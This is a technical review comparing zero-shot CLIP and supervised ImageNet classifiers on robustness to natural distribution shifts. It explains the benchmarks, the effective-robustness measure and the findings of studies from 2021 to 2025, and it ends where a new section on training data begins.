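# Zero-shot and supervised ImageNet models: which properties of their representations explain robustness to distribution shift

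## Two kinds of image classifier and how their robustness is measured

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the standard benchmark for this task after 2010, and in 2015 a research team announced a neural network that beat the human score on it. Such networks do much worse on pictures from other sources, even when they show the same kinds of objects. These pictures include new photographs, sketches, paintings, and objects at unusual angles. Researchers call a change in the data but not the task a distribution shift, and they call a classifier robust if it keeps most of its accuracy under that shift.

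In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. Classifiers built from CLIP lost much less accuracy under these shifts than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Something in how the two kinds of model encode images is presumably associated with that difference. To look for it, we need to know fairly exactly how each kind works and how robustness is measured.

### ImageNet and supervised training

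In most of this literature, "ImageNet" means the thousand-category subset used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. They entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian for more variety. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk voted on whether each image showed the object. The resulting labels were very accurate, with 5 errors found in a hand check of 1,500 test images. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Some of the categories are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog.

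The organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images, though many call it test accuracy. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring category is correct.

A supervised classifier has two parts: an encoder that turns the pixels into a list of numbers, and a linear layer that turns that list into one score per category. Training starts from random weights and goes through the labelled images many times, adjusting both parts so that the correct category's score rises relative to the other 999. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) used 90 passes over the data for the supervised ResNets in *Interpreting CLIP*, a comparison of 39 models. The model learns only from the pixels and the label, and the label for a photograph of a whippet on a beach is just "whippet". In this report, a *supervised ImageNet model*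 is a classifier trained from scratch in this way only on ImageNet.

The image encoder is often a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT). A ResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the base model size (L is large) and 16 is the patch width in pixels. Both designs work for supervised training and for CLIP, so researchers can hold the architecture fixed and compare only the effects of training.

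### How CLIP training works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used the text that already accompanies images on the web as a training signal, so that they would not depend on hired annotators. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query to keep common subjects from dominating the dataset.

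CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns by matching whole captions with images. Its developers first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it took three times as long to learn ImageNet's categories as a simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Switching from predicting words to matching captions with images made training another four times more efficient.

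A CLIP model has an image encoder $f_v$ and a text encoder $f_t$, and both output vectors of the same length. Training takes a batch of $B$ pairs at a time. For image $x_i$ and text $t_j$ it computes the cosine similarity

$$s_{ij} = \cos\big(f_v(x_i),\, f_t(t_j)\big),$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The result is a square table of similarities with the true pairs on its diagonal. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table held 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion incorrect ones. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

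$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_v + \mathcal{L}_t\right), \qquad
\mathcal{L}_v = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}, \qquad
\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

In $\mathcal{L}_v$ the text stays fixed and the denominator runs over all the images in the batch, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct image for that text. In $\mathcal{L}_t$ the image stays fixed and the denominator runs over the texts. The negative logarithm turns a probability near 1 into a loss near 0, and a small probability into a large loss. Raising the similarity of a true pair reduces the loss by increasing the numerator, and lowering the similarity of mismatched pairs reduces it by shrinking the rest of the denominator. Training therefore draws each image towards its own text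 and pushes it away from the other texts in the batch. The loss averages the two directions because a low loss in one does not guarantee a low loss in the other. For example, a caption can match its own image better than any other caption does, yet match a different image even better.

The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, which sets how much a given difference in similarity counts. The model learns it along with its other parameters. If the correct pairing has a cosine of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2, the correct pairing gets about four times the weight of the wrong one at $\tau = 0.07$, the starting value, and about 22,000 times the weight at $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed.

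A supervised ImageNet model sorts images into the same thousand classes throughout training, while CLIP, according to Radford and colleagues, in effect gets a new classification problem at every step. Each problem has 32,768 classes, with one example image per class and a natural-language description that defines it.

### From class names to a classifier

None of this produces a score for "whippet". To get one, Radford and colleagues put each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a whippet." and run the sentence through the text encoder. The resulting vectors serve as the classifier. If $t_k$ is the sentence for category $k$, the score of that category for image $x$ is

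$$\text{logit}_k(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cos\big(f_v(x), f_t(t_k)\big) = \left(W\,\frac{f_v(x)}{\lVert f_v(x)\rVert}\right)_k, \qquad
W_k = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{f_t(t_k)}{\lVert f_t(t_k)\rVert}.$$

The second form follows from the first because the cosine between two vectors is their dot product after each has been scaled to length one. Each row of the matrix $W$ is one category's normalised text embedding multiplied by the constant $1/\tau$. Multiplying $W$ by the normalised image embedding gives all thousand scores at once. $W$ has the same form as the linear layer on top of a supervised model, but its weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images.

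The wording of the sentences affects CLIP's accuracy. ImageNet has separate categories for the crane that lifts loads and the crane that flies, so the name alone is ambiguous. Putting the name into the simple sentence above raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences per category added another 3.5 points. With this averaging, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%, which matches the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

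A classifier of this sort, which has not been trained on ImageNet's labels, is called a *zero-shot model*. The name is slightly misleading, because zero-shot learning used to mean recognising categories that were absent from training, and CLIP's training data surely contained images of whippets alongside the word "whippet". Radford and colleagues even added every synonym set from WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, to their list of search queries.

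Both kinds of classifier pass an image through an encoder and apply a matrix to the result. For an image $x$, the *activation vector* $h = f_v(x)$ is the list of numbers that the encoder outputs at its last layer, and each position in the list is a feature. The *representation* is the space of these vectors, together with the way the encoder arranges images in it. Crabbé and colleagues focus on the last layer because the matrix is applied only to that layer's output, and because, when they compared zero-shot models layer by layer with versions trained further on ImageNet, the similarity often fell sharply there.

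Every model in the comparison has an $h$ and a $W$, so one can compute the same statistic for all of them. But the zero-shot classifier divides $h$ by its length before using it, so only the direction of $h$ affects its prediction, whereas an ordinary linear layer also uses the length.

### Five test sets

Crabbé and colleagues average robustness over five test sets, following earlier work on CLIP. All five are natural shifts, made up of pictures that nobody altered to create the shift. Synthetic shifts come from adding noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, stress the distinction because robustness to synthetic shifts carries over poorly to natural ones. Among the non-standard models they tested, robustness to image corruptions correlated with robustness on ImageNet-V2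 at only $r = 0.24$.

Of the five, ImageNet-V2 is designed to differ least from the original ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with Flickr photographs from a similar period and the same instructions to crowd workers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though it should have stayed the same. They think the new images are probably slightly harder. They doubt that years of tuning on the old images explain the drop, because the ranking of the models barely changed.

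*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroidery and similar renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet had left these out because its annotators were instructed to gather "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." The objects are still recognisable, but the textures and fine image statistics are unlike those of ImageNet photographs.

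Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It contains only sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale, with more than 50,000 images across all thousand categories. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats the content of ImageNet-Sketch as a subset of ImageNet-R. An average over the five shifts therefore counts drawings roughly twice.

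ObjectNet consists of photographs whose staging differs from ImageNet's. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that ObjectNet's makers crowd-sourced the images while controlling the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet.

ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet in how its images were selected. As *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes, its creators downloaded images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then removed every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. That left 7,500 unmodified images in 200 categories. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight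 points on ImageNet-A. They suspect that such filtering mostly yields images that are hard for the kind of model used as the filter. Because the ResNet-50 was a supervised ImageNet model, ImageNet-A arguably puts supervised models at a disadvantage when they are compared with zero-shot models.

The five test sets also differ greatly in how much they lower accuracy. A typical ResNet loses about 11 points on ImageNet-V2, while the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested lost 56 on ImageNet-R. The harder sets therefore account for most of the average drop.

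### Two measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the accuracy ratio, the average accuracy on the five shifts divided by the accuracy on ImageNet. A ratio of 100% would mean that the model loses no accuracy, on average, under the shifts.

Raw accuracy on shifted images is not an adequate measure of robustness, as Taori and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, mainly because it is more accurate in general, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

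Their remedy is to compare each model with what its ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect. They tested 204 models, 78 of them trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. For those 78, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the dataset shifts very well, almost perfectly in the case of ImageNet-V2. Writing $\beta$ for the fitted trend, they define *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

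A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero however accurate it is. Crabbé and colleagues fitted the trend for the average of the five shifts, using the baseline accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, and obtained

$$\text{ER} = \text{ACC}(S) - \text{logit}^{-1}\Big(0.76\cdot\text{logit}\big(\text{ACC}(I)\big) - 1.49\Big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\text{ACC}(I)$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $\text{ACC}(S)$ is average accuracy on the shifts. The correlation along the line is $r = 0.99$. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and on that scale the models fall on a straight line. Its inverse, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the prediction back into an accuracy.

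The line predicts 18% accuracy on the shifts for a model with 50% on ImageNet, 30% for one with 70%, 39% for one with 80% and 54% for one with 90%. The supervised ResNet-50 of Crabbé and colleagues scores 70% on ImageNet and 30% on the shifts, exactly on the line. The accuracy ratio rises along the line from about 37% to about 60%, so by that measure an ordinary supervised model looks more robust merely because it is more accurate. Crabbé and colleagues report both measures and reach similar conclusions from them.

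Three classifiers share the ViT-B/16 architecture: OpenAI's CLIP used zero-shot, the same model fine-tuned (trained further on ImageNet's labels), and a supervised ImageNet model. The zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy is 0.68, which has a logit of 0.754. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.917, whose inverse logit is 0.286. The trend therefore predicts about 29% accuracy on the shifts, but the model scores 60%, about 31 points higher.

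| Classifier (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Accuracy ratio | Predicted by the trend | ER, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, zero-shot | 68% | 60% | 88% | 29% | 31 |
| OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned | 81% | 55% | 68% | 40% | 14–15 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 80% | 41% | 51% | 39% | 2 |

The accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, which can change each ER by about a point, so the supervised model's ER of 2 points is close to zero. The supervised model is 12 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but 19 points less accurate on the shifts, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would mean picking the worse model for sketches.

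A model with high effective robustness can still have low accuracy. Crabbé and colleagues also include a zero-shot ResNet-50 whose CLIP training used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. It scores 32% on ImageNet and 18% on the shifts, which gives it an ER of about 7 points by the formula. The supervised ResNet-50 has an ER of zero but classifies 30% of the shifted images correctly. Taori and colleagues foresaw cases like this and proposed a second measure for judging interventions, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a model is modified. They want a useful intervention to raise both. Effective robustness is also defined relative to ImageNet, so a model that is robust by this measure may not be robust relative to another dataset.

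### Three tests for a candidate property

If researchers find a property of the activation vectors or of $W$ in CLIP, whether that property is related to robustness depends on the answers to three further questions.

Comparing CLIP only with supervised models is a poor test of whether the property separates robust models from non-robust ones, because supervised models differ from CLIP in training data, loss and use of text. A better control is *ImageNet-Captions CLIP*, which is trained with CLIP's loss but only on ImageNet images and the text that originally accompanied them on the web. This model has no effective robustness, so if it also has the property, the property probably comes from training with language.

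One test is whether the property also ranks the models within the robust group by effective robustness (ER), which the formula puts between about 7 and about 38 points for the zero-shot models of Crabbé and colleagues. A property can separate the two groups without passing this test. Encoder size complicates the ranking because ER rises among OpenAI's own models from about 20 points for the ResNet-50 to about 38 for the ViT-L/14, and large and small encoders differ in many ways that may have no bearing on robustness. A ranking among models with the same encoder is therefore better evidence than a ranking across all of them.

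The third test is whether changing the property changes robustness. Even if the other two tests are passed, the same training data could produce both the property and the robustness, with no link between them. To rule that out, one has to alter the property in a model, disturb as little else as possible, and measure robustness again. Almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy on the shifted images, so the drop has to be larger than the accompanying loss of accuracy on ImageNet would predict.

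## The robustness gap between zero-shot and supervised models

### The 2021 comparison

Before CLIP, most studies of how classifiers fail on new images tested only models trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues pointed out that such studies could not show whether the failures came from deep learning, ImageNet, or some combination of the two. They expected zero-shot models to do better because models that never trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only there, such as a background that usually accompanies a class. They added that a zero-shot model can still rely on misleading patterns if its training data shares them with the test images.

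Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with the models that Taori and colleagues had collected, testing them on the five shifts and on two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. They defined the "robustness gap" as the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on the shifted sets, counting only the ImageNet classes that each shifted set covers. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness (ER) than the ImageNet models, and CLIP shrank the gap by up to 75%.

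The video sets make that figure harder to interpret because their categories are broader than ImageNet's. To recognise a "person" in YouTube-BB, an ImageNet classifier has to pool its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, whereas CLIP can use the word "person". Building a separate CLIP classifier for each test set from that set's class names raised average ER by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets. That advantage comes from the text encoder and has little to do with how CLIP represents images. The average over the five shifts excludes the video sets, which avoids most of the problem.

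The most direct comparison is between the best CLIP model, a ViT-L/14, and a supervised ResNet-101, since both score 76.2% on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the ResNet-101's accuracy on each shift, and Radford and colleagues give the other scores below. The last column shows the result of the ER formula for the five-shift average.

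| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of five | ER, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, supervised | 76.2 | 64.3 | 37.7 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 2.7 | 32.5 | −3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 38 |
| CLIP encoder, classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 25 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 68.7 | 21 |
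| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 68.5 | 84.9 | 71.2 | 20 |

Zero-shot CLIP leads the ResNet-101 by only 6 points on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but by 51 on ImageNet-R. Its largest lead, 75 points, is on ImageNet-A, which was filtered to keep images that a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified. Excluding ImageNet-A reduces CLIP's average lead from 41 points to 33, so the filtering explains some of the gap but not most of it. Using ObjectNet's own class names adds 2.3 points to CLIP's score on that dataset.

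The last two models in the table also lie well above the trend, although both finished their training on ImageNet labels. FixResNeXt-101 first trained on Instagram photographs and their hashtags, and Noisy Student used the large JFT-300M image collection. Taori and colleagues had already found that, among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, those with clearly positive ER had mostly trained on far more data than ImageNet, though extra data did not always help. Models with positive ER therefore existed before zero-shot CLIP, which was the most extreme case.

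### What happens when ImageNet labels come back in

Radford and colleagues then kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on top of it, known as a linear probe, using ImageNet's labelled images. Each image keeps the same activation vector $h$, and only the matrix $W$ changes. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, an improvement that had taken the field roughly three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Of the five main shifts, accuracy rose only on ImageNet-V2, by about 6 points. On the other four it fell, by 1.9 points for ImageNet-A, 2.8 for ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 for ObjectNet and 4.7 for ImageNet-R. The new classifier evidently learned something that helps mainly on photographs collected the way ImageNet's were.

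Few-shot classifiers trained on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class had higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, but the advantage faded as more labels raised their ImageNet accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP was also clearly more robust than a few-shot classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the loss of robustness isn't just a side effect of higher ImageNet accuracy.

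Radford and colleagues say the benefit almost entirely disappears once the classifier has trained on all of ImageNet, but they compare it with the best earlier models, such as the last two in the table, which also have high ER. Measured against the trend for ordinary ImageNet models, the linear probe keeps 25 of the original 38 points. Of the 13 points lost, 11 result from its much higher ImageNet accuracy, which raises the accuracy the trend predicts on the shifts from 35% to 46%. Actual accuracy on the shifts falls by only 2 points.

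The encoder is identical before and after, so no property of $h$ alone can explain the 13 points. But a large surplus remains with a $W$ trained on ImageNet labels, which suggests that much of it comes from the encoder.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar loss with another measure. It ranks the images in each class by how strongly they contain spurious cues, meaning features that often accompany the class without being part of it. A model's effective robustness (ER) is how far its accuracy on the images with the weakest cues exceeds the accuracy predicted from the images with the strongest cues. Of the 89 models tested, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest ER, and CLIP's ER dropped significantly after a linear classifier was trained on top of it on ImageNet.

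### Adding a second reference distribution

ImageNet is the obvious reference set for ER only when the models were trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how much this matters by comparing ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on the captioned photographs of YFCC-15M. For a second reference set, they held out some YFCC images and labelled them automatically by matching their captions to ImageNet's class names.

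The YFCC models did better on ImageNet-V2 than their reference accuracy predicted when ImageNet was the reference. When YFCC was the reference, the ImageNet models mostly did better relative to their reference accuracy, even though the models and their ImageNet-V2 accuracy were the same.

A made-up example shows why. Model A is trained on ImageNet and scores 75% there, 55% on YFCC and 60% on a shifted test set. Model B is trained on YFCC and scores 55% on ImageNet, 75% on YFCC and the same 60% on the shifted set.

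1. Take ImageNet as the reference. The trend comes from models like A, which score 60% on the shifted set when they score 75% on ImageNet. For a model with 55% on ImageNet, the trend might predict 42%.
2. Model B has 55% on ImageNet but 60% on the shifted set, so its ER is 18 points. Model A has an ER of zero.
3. Take YFCC as the reference instead. Now the trend comes from models like B, and the same reasoning gives A an ER of 18 points and B an ER of zero.

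Each model looks robust when the reference is data it did not train on, because its accuracy there is low and so is the prediction. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies at once:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet, $y$ is accuracy on the second reference set, and the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a regression over all the models. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. If the two weights are equal, the plane predicts the same accuracy for A and B, and neither has any surplus.

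They fitted one plane to 103 models trained on ImageNet, YFCC or mixtures of the two, and another to 107 models with LAION, a web collection of image-text pairs, in place of YFCC. They averaged over four of the five shifts, leaving out ImageNet-A because of its filtering. With both references, average effective robustness fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 for the YFCC models and from 6.0 to 0.0 for the LAION models. The plane also fitted much better. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variance in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two references together explained 98%.

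ER is this close to zero partly because the regression includes the CLIP models being evaluated. A stronger test used downloaded models that were excluded from the fit. For OpenCLIP models (an open reproduction of CLIP) trained on LAION, average ER fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. Results varied by dataset, with the models still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and slightly below it on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

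The effect also appears in models trained without language. On variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, supervised ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 2.6 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, and about zero when ImageNet was added as a second.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This is correct under their definition, which controls for accuracy on LAION, but that control also removes any advantage a model gained from training on LAION. A model that recognises 60% of sketches does so whichever reference set the regression uses. The result is therefore closer to a partial explanation of the gap, based on the training distribution, than to evidence that there is no gap. Shi and colleagues note that the shifted sets may be more familiar to web-trained models than to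 ImageNet models. Their method also requires knowing what each model trained on, so it cannot directly show whether their conclusion holds for OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

### Stronger supervised models

A supervised model can also make up for low ER with high accuracy. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared four models of about the same size: supervised and CLIP versions of ViT-B/16 and of ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional design. The supervised models were more accurate on most of the robustness test sets, but the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

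This does not necessarily contradict the 2021 result, because the models differed widely in ImageNet accuracy. The two supervised models scored 85.5% and the two CLIP models 66% to 67%. From those scores, the ER trend predicts 46% on the five shifts for the supervised models and about 28% for the CLIP models. The CLIP models still scored higher on two sets, despite a predicted deficit of 18 or 19 points. The supervised models had also trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 21,000 categories, before training on the usual thousand, so they were not supervised ImageNet models in the strict sense.

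The accuracies Wang, Jia and colleagues report for another pair of ViT-B/16s follow much the same pattern. Their supervised model scores 84.2% on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP 66.9%. CLIP is ahead by 27 points on ImageNet-R, 10 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2 on ObjectNet, and behind by 12 on ImageNet-V2 and 1 on ImageNet-A. Over these five datasets, CLIP averages 58% and the supervised model 53%. When the supervised model is strong enough, most of CLIP's remaining lead in raw accuracy comes from drawings and other renditions.

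Vishniakov and colleagues also looked at which images the models get wrong, using ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations for 16 factors such as pose, texture and occlusion. For each factor they computed

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all images}},$$

and the CLIP models had lower ratios than the supervised ones. This is weaker evidence for CLIP than it seems. A model that is wrong on 33% of all images cannot have a ratio above 3, while one that is wrong on 14.5% can reach nearly 7. Vishniakov and colleagues caution that the ratio is relative to overall accuracy, where the two kinds of model are 18 points apart. Their practical advice is to use a supervised ConvNeXt when the target images resemble ImageNet and CLIP when they differ a lot.

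### Corruptions, attacks and written words

All these comparisons use natural shifts. Wang, Jia and colleagues also tested CLIP on three synthetic shifts and eleven kinds of adversarial attack. The synthetic shifts include ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs, and Stylized ImageNet. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image to cause a wrong answer. On these tests, CLIP averaged 11.8 points below the corresponding supervised models.

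That number exaggerates CLIP's weakness, because the CLIP models were also 14 to 17 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Wang, Jia and colleagues found that CLIP's ER on these tests was comparable to that of the supervised models. CLIP lost its usual advantage but did not, on the whole, do worse than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of attack. In the ImageNet tests, attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. When the attacker had full access to the network, accuracy fell to near zero for most models, supervised or not. When the attacker could only query the model's outputs, the supervised ViT-B/16 kept about 75% accuracy and CLIP's ViT-B/16 about 43%. Other attacks used images prepared against a separate ResNet-152. CLIP's ResNet-101 did better on these than the supervised ResNet-101, for example 55.6% against 52.0%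 with the simplest method, presumably because the supervised network is more similar to the ResNet-152.

CLIP can, however, be misled by writing in an image, a weakness that supervised models barely share. Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet validation image. The supervised ViT-B/16 still classified 80% of the images correctly, while CLIP classified only 46% correctly and chose the written class a quarter of the time. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, so it responds to words in a picture as well as to objects. *From What to How* (2025) examined more than 220 failure cases across several CLIP vision transformers and found that CLIP was less easily misled by spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers were, but did much worse with writing in the image and with ambiguous class names such as "crane".

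### A test set built from CLIP's own mistakes

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set around CLIP's errors, roughly as ImageNet-A was built around a supervised model's errors. They argued that the usual distribution-shift test sets capture misleading patterns in ImageNet, and that a fair test of CLIP requires misleading patterns from CLIP's own training data.

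Their test set, CounterAnimal, contains animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M (400 million image-text pairs). They kept each animal for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and put photographs with the best background in an "easy" group and those with the worst in a "hard" group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognises 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures against the sky but 42% in trees.

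Because the photographs were selected to make this one model fail, its overall drop of 30 points means little. Other CLIP models provide a better test. The table shows the drop from easy to hard, in points, for two encoders and five training sets.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's private data | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 |
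| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 |

The backgrounds mislead all of these models, including those trained on other data, but they affect larger encoders less. Increasing the LAION training set from 400 million to two billion pairs helps by only a point or two. The more carefully filtered DataComp and DFN sets help more.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that, among models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs, supervised ImageNet models lose less accuracy on the hard ones than CLIP models do, the reverse of the usual result. This is hard to interpret because the selection of photographs for CounterAnimal probably puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as the selection for ImageNet-A does with supervised models. Still, the result shows that CLIP's advantage doesn't make it immune to all misleading backgrounds.

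*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on spurious backgrounds cannot by itself explain the drops reported for the CLIP models. This seems plausible, since a vulture is usually flying when seen against the sky and perched when seen in a tree, so its pose changes with the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark that addresses this by giving 33 classes the same set of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert, so that object and background vary independently.

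### Distortions for web-trained models

By 2025 some of the older test sets had become too easy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that current models' average accuracy on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C stays near or above 60% as the corruptions get stronger. They also found images in LAION with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression, and argue that such corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for web-trained models. A year earlier, Wang, Jia and colleagues had instead suspected that CLIP does poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacks such images. The two groups studied different models and data, so both could be partly right. But if web data contains many blurred and noisy pictures and CLIP still gains no advantage on ImageNet-C, then having similar images in the training data isn't always enough to produce one.

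LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with six artificial ones that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The rest add glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each corruption comes in five strengths. To check how novel the images were, Li and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between image collections, computed on CLIP features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

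The distortions are hard even for large models. A ViT-H trained on two billion LAION pairs and then on ImageNet labels correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted images, but only 45% of the mosaics and 25% of the images with stickers. Further training on distorted images raised those scores to 81% and 67%, so the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise the objects. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers overall.

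Results on LAION-C don't yet show whether zero-shot models are more robust to unfamiliar distortions, because the web-trained vision transformers and ConvNeXts in its comparison had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. The CLIP models in the earlier comparisons date from 2021 to 2024. Newer image-text encoders, such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder (both 2025), may have a larger or smaller robustness gap.

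### The gap to be explained

The robustness gap that representations might explain is measured against ImageNet accuracy alone. At a given ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot models of the CLIP type classify far more images from the five natural shifts correctly than supervised ImageNet models do. For example, of two models that both score 76.2% on ImageNet, the zero-shot model classifies 74% of the shifted images correctly and the supervised model 33%. Any explanation also has to be consistent with CLIP having no advantage on corruptions, most pixel attacks and CounterAnimal's backgrounds, which rules out a property that would make a representation robust to every kind of change. The gap nearly disappears when the regression also includes accuracy on the web data, so the training data is the first thing to vary.

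## Changing the training data while keeping the method

OpenAI's CLIP and a supervised ImageNet model differ in the number of training images, their source, the use of text and the loss. Since 2022, several groups have trained smaller models that differ in only one of these respects. Their results limit which properties of the representation can explain robustness, because such a property must appear in the robust models and be weaker or absent in the others.

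### The same photographs with captions and with labels

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the source of the images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. The number of images was the easiest to exclude because Taori and colleagues, among others, had already shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same trend.

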